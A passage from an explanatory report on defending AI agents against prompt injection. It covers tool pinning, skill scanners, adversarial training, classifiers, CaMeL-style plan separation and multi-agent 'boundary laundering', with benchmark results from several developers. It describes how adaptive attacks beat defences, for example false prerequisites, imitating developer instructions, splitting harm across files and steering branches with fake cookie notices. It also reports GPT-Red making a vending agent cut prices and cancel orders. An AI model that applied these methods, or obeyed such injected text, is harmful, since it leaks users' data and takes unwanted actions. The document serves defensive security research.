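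| Allowlists | Unknown suppliers and newly registered package names | Hostile text that the reviewer overlooked |
| Scanning | Known code patterns and phrases | New wording, or instructions that resemble normal guidance |

A signature shows who published a file only if the publisher has kept control of the signing key, and it doesn't show whether the contents are safe. The Cline attacker had a valid publishing token, so npm accepted the release. Requiring a signature tied to Cline's own build system might have exposed the malicious release, if users' software checked for one.

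An agent's software can pin a tool description by storing a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if the text does, and asking for approval again when the hash no longer matches. Invariant Labs recommends this against rug pulls. But a remote server can change its behaviour or answers without changing the description. *ProbeID* (2026) describes a check that compares a tool's answers to test requests with its earlier answers. In a rug-pull test with 16 tasks, the check reduced the share of corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7%. It was less successful with changes that came through a registry, refusing only three out of seven.

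Pinning also makes work for users, who have to judge every change or keep running old versions without security fixes. Scheduled rescans would mean fewer decisions, but *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) notes that nobody has measured how often live tools need to be rescanned.

An allowlist is probably the best of the four defenses against attacks written in prose, as long as someone reads the text before approving it. A server's popularity is not a good reason to skip that reading. In Kraishan's census, the scanner reported a serious problem in 7.5% of the most popular tenth of servers and 11.1% of all servers, a small difference given how many more people use the popular ones. The allowlist also has to control which descriptions reach the model. If the software only blocks calls to an unapproved tool, that tool's description can still change how the model uses an approved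 one.

Different scanners miss different attacks. Wang and colleagues explain that scanners using fixed rules fail when an attacker rewrites the code or expresses it as a request in plain language. Scanners based on language models can understand such requests, but instructions in the skill can mislead them. A sandbox records what a skill does during a test, so it misses any harmful part that doesn't run then.

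An attacker can also split the harmful part across several files. In Wang and colleagues' example, the instructions tell the agent to prepare a diagnostic report, a configuration file adds the user's cloud credentials to it, and a script uploads the report. Each step looks like normal troubleshooting. Wang and colleagues' scanner connects such steps across files. On a test set of 200 skills, it wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless ones. At that rate, it would have flagged about 7,500 harmless skills among the 150,108 from public registries, but it flagged only 620 skills in total, of which 400 were malicious. Its false alarm rate was therefore much lower in practice, although nobody knows how many malicious skills it missed.

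*SkillScreen* (2026) scores only the text of SKILL.md, then sends suspicious skills to a person for review. It can catch hostile text that a code scanner would ignore, but not behaviour that exists only in a skill's scripts. A registry would need to scan both the text and the scripts, and a reviewer would still have to decide whether an instruction, such as one to upload a diagnostic report, is part of the skill's real purpose.

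## How well do trained resistance and filters hold up?

Developers can train a model to resist hostile instructions and put filters around it. These defences stop most known attacks, and in developers' own tests the newest models seldom follow injected instructions. But attackers' success rates often rise sharply once they tune their attacks to the defence, so a low rate is convincing only if the testers tried hard to break the defence.

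### Prompts, training, priorities and classifiers

The simplest defences change only the prompt. Delimiters mark where outside text begins and ends, and the prompt instructs the model to treat everything between them as data. Spotlighting uses special tokens to help the model tell trusted from untrusted text. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. In the office assistant example, the manager's request would appear before and after the supplier's email.

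In adversarial training, developers collect attacks, pair each one with the response the model should have given, and train the model on the pairs. They can also train it to follow an order of priority among instruction sources, like the one in Codex's roles. This order is often called an instruction hierarchy, and it gives text from a tool no authority.

A classifier is a separate model that reads the agent's inputs or outputs and estimates how likely they are to contain an attack. The surrounding software blocks anything that scores above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but blocks more harmless text. If an agent reads 300 harmless emails and web pages a day, a classifier with a false alarm rate of 1% would wrongly flag about three of them.

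### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

An adaptive attack is designed and tuned against the particular defence it faces. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, a team including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences with such attacks. They argued that most earlier tests had used fixed lists of old attacks, or general search methods with little computing power.

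They drew on four families of attack:

- Gradient methods estimate how changing each token would affect the model's output. They are less reliable for text than for images, because a word cannot change by a tiny amount.
- In reinforcement learning, a language model proposes attacks, and training adjusts its weights to favour those that score well.
- Search methods keep the most successful attacks and have a language model rewrite them, over many rounds.
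- Human attackers took part in an online competition with more than 500 participants.

For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to succeed.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text with special tokens | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds optimised protective text to the prompt | 98% |
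| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Classify text as safe or unsafe | Above 90% each |
| PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret key | Every case tested |
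| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly defend against jailbreaks, and the others target prompt injection. The researchers tested each defence much as it was originally tested, so the rates should not be used to rank the defences.

Success rates against spotlighting and sandwiching were as low as 1% with a benchmark's fixed attacks, and MetaSecAlign reported 2%. Some of the adaptive attacks that later defeated these defences used the false prerequisite, an instruction that claims to be a step towards fulfilling the manager's request. Repeating that request, as sandwiching does, does little to stop such an instruction. Against the specially trained models, attackers often imitated the developer's instructions. The classifiers missed text that read like routine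 company policy, and a threshold strict enough to catch it would also block many genuine messages.

People as a group were still better attackers than software. On a selected set of scenarios, automated search succeeded in 69% and the human participants succeeded in all of them. The human result combines all participants, so a typical participant would not necessarily beat the software.

The tests deliberately favoured the attackers, who had ample computing power and, in the automated tests of classifiers, received the classifier's confidence score after each attempt. A criminal attacking a commercial product would rarely have that score, so the results do not predict how often ordinary attacks succeed. In INFUSE, labels and repeated instructions greatly reduced the success of attacks that had not been tuned to defeat them. Nasr and colleagues consider classifiers useful against unsophisticated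 attackers, but they object to treating a low attack success rate on a fixed test as evidence that a defence would withstand a determined attacker.

### How Google trained Gemini to resist

Google found the same problem in its own model. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes tests in which a user asks Gemini to summarise an email or calendar event that contains hostile text, after a conversation that included private information such as a passport number. The attack succeeds if Gemini makes a correct function call that sends this information to the attacker.

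The attacker does not know the number in advance, so one hostile text has to work across many conversations. The researchers used three automated methods to write such texts and tested the texts on 500 new conversations. In every setting, at least one method succeeded against Gemini 2.0 without defences more than 70% of the time. Writing a highly successful attack cost less than $10.

They then tried eight defences, including spotlighting, paraphrasing outside text and several classifiers. In 16 of 24 combinations of attack and defence, an attack tuned to the defence did at least as well as one tuned to the undefended model. In the other eight it did worse, possibly because the defence gave the attacker's software poor feedback without removing the weakness. A careful test therefore needs both kinds of attack.

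Google added adversarial training for Gemini 2.5. The researchers generated thousands of successful attacks in varied conversations and paired each with a safe response that completed the user's task and ignored the attack. They trained the model on these examples, then used reinforcement learning, and report no noticeable loss of general ability.

In a test on 1,799 prompts, attacks tuned to Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time against that model and 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. The researchers then tuned new attacks to Gemini 2.5.

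| Attack method | Source of the hostile text | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | Email | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| TAP | Calendar event | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | Email | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Actor Critic | Calendar event | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | Email | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Beam Search | Calendar event | 98.6% | 0% |

Training lowered the mean of the six attack success rates from 89% to 42%. It almost eliminated Beam Search attacks, which add strings of random tokens, but was much less effective against TAP and Actor Critic, which use ordinary language. The training examples included the email tool but not the calendar tool. That may help explain why TAP still worked so well with the calendar tool, although the other two methods became much less effective with both tools.

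Gemini 2.5 dates from 2025, so these rates do not describe Google's current models, but they show how misleading a test with only old attacks can be. Although the 18% and the 94.6% came from different sets of tools and data, Shi and colleagues write that without the new attacks they would have concluded that the model was more robust than it was.

In the hardest case, a plain warning helped more than the training did. The warning came after the untrusted text and told the model not to reveal private information. Against TAP and the calendar event, the warning alone held the attack success rate to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, and combining it with Gemini 2.5 lowered the rate to 6.2%. But a blanket ban on sharing private information would also stop the purchasing manager from having bank details sent to the finance team. Shi and colleagues say the warning probably suits their simple test, where one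 extra function call completes the attack, and may do worse against longer attacks.

### Training against an automated attacker

*GPT‑Red* (2026) describes how OpenAI trains a model, GPT-Red, to attack other models while they learn to resist. GPT-Red earns a reward when an injection works. The defending models earn a reward for resisting the attack and completing their original task, so refusing everything earns them nothing. As they improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks.

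In a copy of a public prompt-injection contest, GPT-Red found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. It also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red made the real agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

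OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed against 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. One type of attack, which imitates the model's own reasoning, had worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time but now worked less than 10% of the time. OpenAI says the model's general abilities did not suffer.

This method answers part of the criticism in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Nasr and colleagues point out that, for image models, training on a fixed set of attacks failed, while generating new attacks during training gave real protection against attacks of the same type. Protection against other types is less certain, since the 0.05% measures resistance to the attacker that supplied the training examples. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) also reports that attacks succeeded more often when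 they reached GPT-5.6 through tools and outside content.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports further progress on indirect injection. The share of attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so failures fell by a factor of about 18. Astra scored 99.99% on resisting attempts to override higher-priority instructions. OpenAI has retired two older injection tests because recent models had reached the maximum scores.

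These tests also use GPT-Red, and OpenAI trained Astra with the same approach. In one set of jailbreak tests, half the prompts came from an attacker that had not supplied any training data, which better checks whether resistance carries over to new attackers. OpenAI describes no such split for the injection tests. Even a failure rate of 0.21% could matter at scale. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would have a 19% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

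### Why known secrets are easier to protect

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, April 2026) seems to offer a defence that adaptive attackers cannot beat. The researchers put three secrets, including an access token, in the developer's instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro. A second copy of the model tried to extract them by direct injection. In each of up to 500 rounds, it sent ten messages and used the answers to improve its best attempts.

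| Defence | Round in which the attacker extracted the secrets |
|---|---|
| Input filter (fixed patterns and a classifier) | 39 |
| Rules against revealing credentials | 49 |
| Delimiters | 84 |
| Order of priority stated in the prompt | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
| Output filter | Never |
| All of these combined | Never |

The output filter is ordinary code that blocks any answer containing text from the developer's instructions, however the prompt is worded. Its task is also much easier than an input filter's, because it only has to detect three known strings rather than every way of asking for a secret.

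The study reports no leaks past the output filter in 15,000 attacks, although it describes six runs of 5,000, which would make 30,000. A larger problem is that the software used to count leaks ran almost the same check as the filter, searching each answer for the secrets and for phrases from the instructions. An answer that encoded a secret or spelled it out letter by letter could pass the filter and still count as safe, as Deep and colleagues acknowledge. Their result therefore shows only that the filter blocks exact copies.

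The combined defences also did better without the output filter than the paper's conclusion implies. Of 5,000 attacks, 23 caused some kind of leak, and the highest score was 0.10. Each complete secret scored 0.30, so none of the leaks contained a complete secret. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, a company that sells security testing, and the paper recommends the company's product.

For every defence that failed, scores stayed near zero for a long time and then jumped when the attacker found an approach that worked, so a short test would have missed most of the failures. Sandwiching leaked in only 0.4% of cases over 25 rounds, and the worst leak was a fragment of the instructions.

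An output filter is still a sensible protection for an access token, though keeping the token out of the prompt is better. Harmful actions are harder to recognise because no list of forbidden strings defines them. Sending a supplier's bank details to the finance team is part of the office assistant's job, but sending the same message to a stranger is a leak. A filter would need information about who the recipient is and what the manager wanted, and the manager may never have named the recipient. An attacker can also split the harm across several calls that each look normal. Software can check some of this with fixed rules about recipients, but judging intent in general requires another model, which an attacker may also be able to mislead.

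### What 15 attempts reveal

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, compares several developers' models on an indirect injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Its 28 scenarios cover coding, computer use and other tools, with attack goals such as stealing data or making unwanted payments. People wrote the attacks in a contest, and the testers kept 1,130 that worked well across different models. The card reports the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts.

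The last column of the table shows the chance that at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed. It uses the same formula as for the command backdoor, 1 − (1 − p)¹⁵, where p is the success rate for one attempt.

| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts, measured | 15 attempts, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

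The measured rates are lower than the formula predicts, by a wide margin for GPT-5.6 Sol. One likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose each attempt works 14% of the time in 22% of scenarios and never works in the rest. Averaged over all scenarios, a single attempt would succeed 3.1% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 20% of the time, close to the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the vulnerable scenarios alone, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 90% of the time. A model that detects one attack will probably also detect a close copy, so similar attacks may fail together.

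Anthropic does not explain how it grouped the attacks into attempts, so readers cannot tell from the numbers how much each cause contributes. In its test of agents that operate a computer, an automated attacker made 200 attempts against Opus 5 with extended thinking in each of 14 scenarios. Across all scenarios, 0.54% of attempts succeeded, but every success was in one scenario, where the rate was about 7.5%. The average would therefore understate the risk to a company whose use of the agent resembles that scenario.

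An attacker's chance of success also grows with the number of attempts. On an older Gray Swan benchmark, an attack on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The measured rates were lower, apparently because some scenarios resisted repeated attempts.

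All these benchmark attacks came from a fixed set, so the attacker did not learn from one attempt to the next. A real attacker could learn and succeed more often than the formula predicts, as the sudden breakthroughs in Deep and colleagues' study suggest. But a real attacker may also get fewer attempts, because each failed email could alert someone.

The comparison between companies needs some care because Anthropic ran it and the test conditions may have differed. Anthropic tested the Claude models without their extra safeguards, but tested other models through public services that may have had some, which would favour its competitors. The strongest model from another company, Meta's Muse Spark, had an attack success rate of 16.5% within 15 attempts. The two smaller versions of GPT-5.6 had rates of 30.4% and 43.9%, so a company that switches to a cheaper version may lose much of the protection.

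Developers' reports are hard to compare because each developer measures different things. VentureBeat compared documents available in spring 2026 and found that Anthropic had published injection tests for four kinds of use, OpenAI for one and Google for none. Only Anthropic showed how attack success rates grew with repeated attempts.

### Browser agents with and without safeguards

Anthropic's best results are for browsers. Its browser test has 129 scenarios with attacks by professional testers, and the agent always encounters the hostile text. Each scenario allows ten attempts. The table shows results with extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before acting.

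| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios with a success, no safeguards | Successful attempts, auto mode | Scenarios with a success, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

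Auto mode, Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards, combines probes that flag suspicious content before the model acts on it with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. Mythos 5 relied heavily on these safeguards. Without them, almost a third of attack attempts succeeded, even though it was among the most resistant models on the Gray Swan benchmark. A model's resistance in one setting is therefore a poor predictor of its resistance in another.

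An attack has to get past both layers. If they fail independently, the chance of that is

P(attack succeeds) = P(model obeys and probes miss it) × P(classifier misses the action)

If two layers fail independently and each lets through 5% of attacks, together they would let through 0.25%. Independence is more plausible for the probes and the classifier than for two input filters, because the probes examine incoming content and the classifier examines outgoing actions. But a false prerequisite convincing enough to pass the probes might also make the action look legitimate to the classifier. Nasr and colleagues found that adaptive attacks still worked against several filters combined.

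Although no attack succeeded in the 129 scenarios, attacks could still succeed in up to 2.9% of scenarios, by the formula that Kraishan used for poisoned tool descriptions. That limit holds only if the 129 are a fair sample of what agents meet on the web. Anthropic selected them, and it does not say whether the testers could tune their attacks to auto mode. It also does not report, alongside these results, how often auto mode blocks harmless actions. The benefit of the probes varied between tests. In coding tests, they reduced the share of successful attempts against Opus 5 from 0.56% to 0.18%, but 4 of 40 scenarios still had at least one success.

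### Is the problem nearly solved?

The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, is optimistic. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, quoted by Willison (2026), was more measured and called the model "very hard to prompt inject successfully". The evidence for optimism is stronger than it was for the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. Anthropic cites their paper and tests its models with tuned attacks and many attempts. Opus 5 also improved on Opus 4.8 in every setting tested, so the gains do not depend on one benchmark.

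The case against trained resistance depends partly on what counts as solving prompt injection. OpenAI said in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) writes that preventing the attack is impossible in the general case, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. One reader replied that the paper Schneier cites as proof concerns jailbreaks, and that a different kind of model might separate trusted text from untrusted text. That objection is reasonable, but the practical problem remains for models that read everything as one sequence of tokens.

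The two views conflict less than they seem to. A browser agent with auto mode can be safe enough against the mostly crude attacks that criminals use now but still be vulnerable to someone who studies its safeguards. How much that matters depends on what the agent can do. One failure in 10,000 attacks may be acceptable for an agent that compares prices, but not for one that can pay invoices, since the attacker chooses when and how often to try. Shi and colleagues therefore recommend combining trained resistance with limits outside the model, such as those in CaMeL.

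A public contest against the finished product would be a better test than any fixed benchmark, because the attackers could respond to the safeguards. Anthropic held such contests for earlier models and was still setting one up for Opus 5 when it published the card.

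## What can system design guarantee when the model is fooled?

Trained resistance and filters still let some attacks through. System designers can also assume that some injections will succeed, and design the system so that certain harms are impossible even then.

Designers can put ordinary software around the model to limit what an attack can do. This software can fix the agent's list of actions before the agent reads anything from untrusted sources. It can also record where each piece of data came from and block the data from being sent to the wrong place. In the strongest designs, hostile text cannot add an action to the list. How well the data is protected depends on the rules people write, and a false statement in an email can still end up in the agent's answer.

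### Separating planning from reading

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing an assistant between a privileged model and a quarantined model. The privileged model receives the user's request and chooses the tool calls but never sees outside content. The quarantined model reads outside content but has no tools. An ordinary program called the controller sits between them, runs the tools and stores the results.

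If a user asks for a summary of the latest email, the planning model requests the email. The controller fetches it, stores it as a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model then requests a summary of that variable. The quarantined model writes the summary, and the controller stores it under another name and shows it to the user. If the email contains an instruction to delete the user's mail, the only model that reads the email cannot delete anything.

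Free text from the quarantined model must never reach the planning model, because it could contain a copy of the injection. Willison allows an exception for output that the controller can verify, such as a choice from a fixed list of categories. He still called the solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build and makes the assistant less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake can let hostile text through. An attacker can also use hostile text in a summary to persuade the user to copy private data to a website.

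In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out a further weakness. In their example, reproduced in Willison's *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the meeting notes and send him a document. The quarantined model extracts the address, but an injection in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The document then goes to the attacker, even though the planning model chose the right steps.

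### How CaMeL works

Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL to close this gap. The planning model writes the whole plan in advance as a short program in a restricted version of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program, calls the tools and attaches labels to every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that the labels record where a value came from (its sources) and who may see it (its readers). Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that allows or denies the call based on the tool, its arguments and their labels.

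CaMeL is a form of information-flow control, which means labelling data by origin and permitted readers, and enforcing the labels whenever the data is used. New values inherit labels from the values that went into them. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, give the usual rule. If a value z comes from x and y, then z is untrusted if either x or y is, and

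readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Suppose only the manager and the finance team are allowed to read the company's bank details, while the supplier is also allowed to read a quote. Only the manager and the finance team are then allowed to read a message that combines the two. A policy can block the message from being sent to the supplier, even though the supplier's address is genuine.

Kolluri and colleagues describe two policies they consider enough for most practical cases. One permits an action only if trusted information led to the decision to take it. The other permits a message only if every recipient may read the data in it.

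The split also helps with privacy. The company that runs the planning model sees only the user's request, and a smaller quarantined model could run on the user's own computer.

### One request with a false address

Suppose the purchasing manager asks the office assistant to find a supplier's latest quote and send the signed order to the contact named in the quote. An attacker has sent a convincing quote with hidden text that gives the attacker's address as the contact's. The planning model sees the manager's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a four-step plan.

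| Step in the plan | Result | What the labels record |
|---|---|---|
| Search the mailbox for the supplier's latest quote | The attacker's email | Source: an outside sender |
| Ask the quarantined model for the contact's address | The attacker's address | Source: the same outside sender |
| Open the signed order | The order | Source: company files. Readers: the manager and the finance team |
| Send the order to the address | The interpreter stops the call | The recipient comes from an untrusted source and is not a permitted reader |

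The injection fools the quarantined model, and the first three steps run normally. The interpreter stops the attack at the fourth step, before the message leaves, and can ask the manager what to do. The hidden text could also have contained an instruction to send the list of supplier bank details, but no step in the plan opens that list.

The policy cannot distinguish a hostile address from a genuine one, so it would also stop the real supplier's address if the assistant had found it only in an email. The manager then has to decide whether the address is right. This prevents a silent theft, but the manager may still approve the wrong address.

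### What CaMeL does and does not guarantee

The strongest guarantee concerns control flow, the choice and order of tool calls. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) explains that CaMeL keeps an agent to a plan based only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Outside data can determine which branch of the plan the agent follows but cannot add one. If the software works correctly, this holds however persuasive the hostile text is.

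That guarantee provides little protection if the plan allows any tool call. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, gave CaMeL a task that involved reading a file and following its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a loop that could call whichever tool the file named. With the policy checks turned off, an attacker could use the file to direct the agent.

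Separation alone does not protect the data that moves through a valid plan. Protecting that data also requires accurate labels and a set of policies that somebody has to write and maintain. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter could lose labels. For example, when a plan inserted an untrusted value into longer text, the interpreter treated the result as trusted.

They also found a subtler leak. A plan can set a public variable and then change it only if a secret bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the variable stays unchanged and keeps its public label, but its value now reveals something about the balance. An attacker who cannot influence the plan would have trouble exploiting this, but it shows that the labels do not cover every way information can escape. Garby and colleagues built a system called LLMbda and proved its central security properties with software that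 checks mathematical proofs.

Neither separation nor labels can establish whether a statement is true. If the manager only wants the finance team to know the total, the message goes through because the recipient is trusted, even if hidden text in the email has made the quarantined model report the wrong total. Garby and colleagues' own agent, Randori, resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked it to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false payment request. Three other systems had trouble with the same kind of task, or with a test that counted a quoted hotel review as an attack.

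CaMeL also trusts some inputs and components that earlier attacks targeted. Poisoned tool descriptions go directly to the planning model, as does hostile text that a user pastes into a request. A backdoored planning model could also write a harmful plan. The policies would still apply, but they might treat an address in the plan as if the user had supplied it.

### How many tasks CaMeL completes

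Most tests of these designs use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 harmless tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and Slack environments. Researchers can run the tasks with or without injections planted in the data the agent reads. A useful design has to block the attacks and still let the agent complete the tasks.

The table combines results from several tests run without attacks. The figure for Claude Haiku 4.5 comes from Nikolaou and colleagues' published counts. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a test of an adapted version of CaMeL.

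| System | Tasks | Share completed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent with GPT-5.5 | All 97 | 88.7% | Peters-Gill and colleagues |
| Ordinary agent with GPT-4.1 | All 97 | 75.3% | Peters-Gill and colleagues |
| CaMeL with GPT-5.2, policy checks off | 16 banking tasks | 66.7% | Garby and colleagues |
| CaMeL with GPT-5.2, policy checks on | 16 banking tasks | 37.5% | Garby and colleagues |
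| CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5, policy checks on | All 97 | 50.5% | Nikolaou and colleagues |
| CaMeL, adapted version | All 97 | 29.9% | *SecureClaw* |

The two GPT-5.2 rows differ only in the policy checks. The other rows use different models and set-ups, so the gaps between them do not measure CaMeL's effect on completion rates. Garby and colleagues also ran CaMeL with MiMo-v2.5, and the checks lowered its completion rate from 70.8% to 37.5%. These rates are imprecise because there were only 16 tasks, each repeated three times.

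Peters-Gill and colleagues compared CaMeL with ordinary agents running the same models on a different benchmark, AssetOpsBench. Even with no policies, CaMeL's task completion rate was 21.6 percentage points lower on average across five models. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, it was 13.4 points lower on average.

None of the 629 attacks on CaMeL in the *SecureClaw* test succeeded. In Garby and colleagues' banking tests, 5 of 622 completed attacks succeeded with CaMeL's policy checks off, and none of 588 succeeded with them on. Separation accounted for most of the protection on this benchmark, because about two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack (97 of 144) required a tool call or a file that would never have been part of the user's plan. An attacker who knew about CaMeL would concentrate on the other third, where a valid plan already contains an action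 the attacker can use, so a real company would need the policies more than these results suggest.

### Agents that work from screenshots

An agent that operates a computer normally looks at the screen before every action. Under strict separation, the model that plans the actions cannot do this, because anything on the screen could be hostile. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to computer-use agents. The planning model writes a complete plan before any model looks at the screen, with branches for situations that may come up, such as a cookie notice or a browser that is already open. While the plan runs, a quarantined model looks at the screen, answers the questions in the plan and finds the positions of buttons.

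These plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 tool calls and 4 branches for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. The system used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent.

Foerster and colleagues report that their design kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance. The figure is based on 109 tasks in the OSWorld benchmark that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved as an ordinary agent. The protected system solved 56.9% of them in at least one of five attempts, but only 28.4% on the first. To benefit from repeated attempts, a deployed system would need a way to recognise the successful one. On a real computer, the failed attempts might also have changed files or sent messages.

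The remaining attack is branch steering, in which an attacker uses what is on the screen to make the agent take a harmful branch of its own plan. In one demonstration, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The plan already included closing such notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's website. CaMeL's policies are hard to apply here because a click at a given position could close a window or submit a payment, depending on what is on the screen.

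The researchers tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code and asking other models to check the quarantined model's answers. Attackers could get past both defences. Adding the checks by other models raised token use to 6.57 times that of an unprotected agent.

### Several agents

Separation can fail when one protected agent gives work to another. Suppose the office assistant has the quarantined model summarise a hostile email, then puts the summary in a message to the finance team's assistant. The first assistant treats the summary as untrusted data, but the second receives the message as its user's instruction and passes it to its planning model.

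In a paper that appeared in October, Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They demonstrated it with three agents that all ran CaMeL. The user wanted a summary of job applicants sent to a colleague on Slack, but a hostile entry in the applicant database made the last agent also email the summary to an outside address.

Multi-CaMeL divides each message between agents into an instruction and a set of variables. The planning model that receives the message gets the instruction but not the contents of the variables. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains data from a tool, and data keeps its labels when it moves between agents.

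They tested this on a version of AgentDojo that divides each task among several agents.

| Protection | Average attack success rate across five models |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% |

Most of the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, although the researchers warn that it might not resist attacks tuned against it. On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by another 3.2 percentage points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models. All these tests ran without data policies, which would lower the rate further. Branch steering also remains possible, since outside data can still determine which part of an existing plan the agents follow.

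### Checking the plan before it runs

CaMeL normally checks each tool call just before it happens, so the agent may already have sent messages or changed files when the last step of a plan turns out to break a rule. In September 2026, Nikolaou and colleagues introduced CaMeLoT, which adds a check of the whole plan before the first tool call. It translates the plan into a diagram of its possible states, and a program called a model checker examines every path through it. If a path breaks a rule, the planning model receives a description of the problem and tries to repair the plan.

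Such a check can enforce rules about order, such as requiring the finance team's approval before any payment. These rules are awkward to express one call at a time. In a test based on the work of a security team, CaMeLoT caught seven unsafe plans, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. The researchers wrote these plans and rules to show what CaMeL cannot express, so the result is weak evidence of how often such problems occur.

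CaMeLoT could fully reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies. Others depend on facts known only once the plan runs, such as who has access to a shared file. An attack that relies on such facts can pass the early check, and CaMeL still has to catch it later.

The early check blocks some safe plans because it has to be cautious when it lacks information. It treats a value as untrusted if it cannot determine the source, and it allows for every possible number of loop repetitions. On AgentDojo without attacks, CaMeLoT completed 51 of the 97 tasks and CaMeL completed 49, but each completed some that the other did not.

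### Simpler limits

Many companies will not rebuild their agents around a custom interpreter. Some simpler measures also work when the model obeys an attacker, but they protect against fewer kinds of harm.

Under Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in October 2025, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session: it processes untrusted input, it can reach private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside (Willison, 2025, *New prompt injection papers*). An agent that needs all three should work under supervision. The rule resembles Willison's three conditions for theft.

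The office assistant has all three properties. A company could follow the rule by letting the assistant read mail and private files but having the manager send any messages. The rule is easy to apply, but an agent with only two of the properties can still cause harm, as with the false licence fee in Zscaler's test. Persistent memory also weakens the rule, which applies to a single session, because hostile text can carry over into the next one.

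Short-lived credentials are less useful to an attacker who steals them. If the token stolen from Cline had expired within an hour, it would have been useless by the time the attacker published the release. A misled agent can still misuse a valid credential during its task, so least privilege is still necessary.

A sandbox restricts the files, programs and network connections available to code that an agent runs, which can keep a malicious program away from the rest of the computer. It does not protect a mailbox that the agent can reach through a separate tool. Some agents have this gap. For example, Codex's sandbox does not cover its MCP tools. CeLLMate, a sandbox for browser agents, applies rules to web requests. Foerster and colleagues consider it hard to extend to agents that control a whole desktop, where a click may not send a web request.

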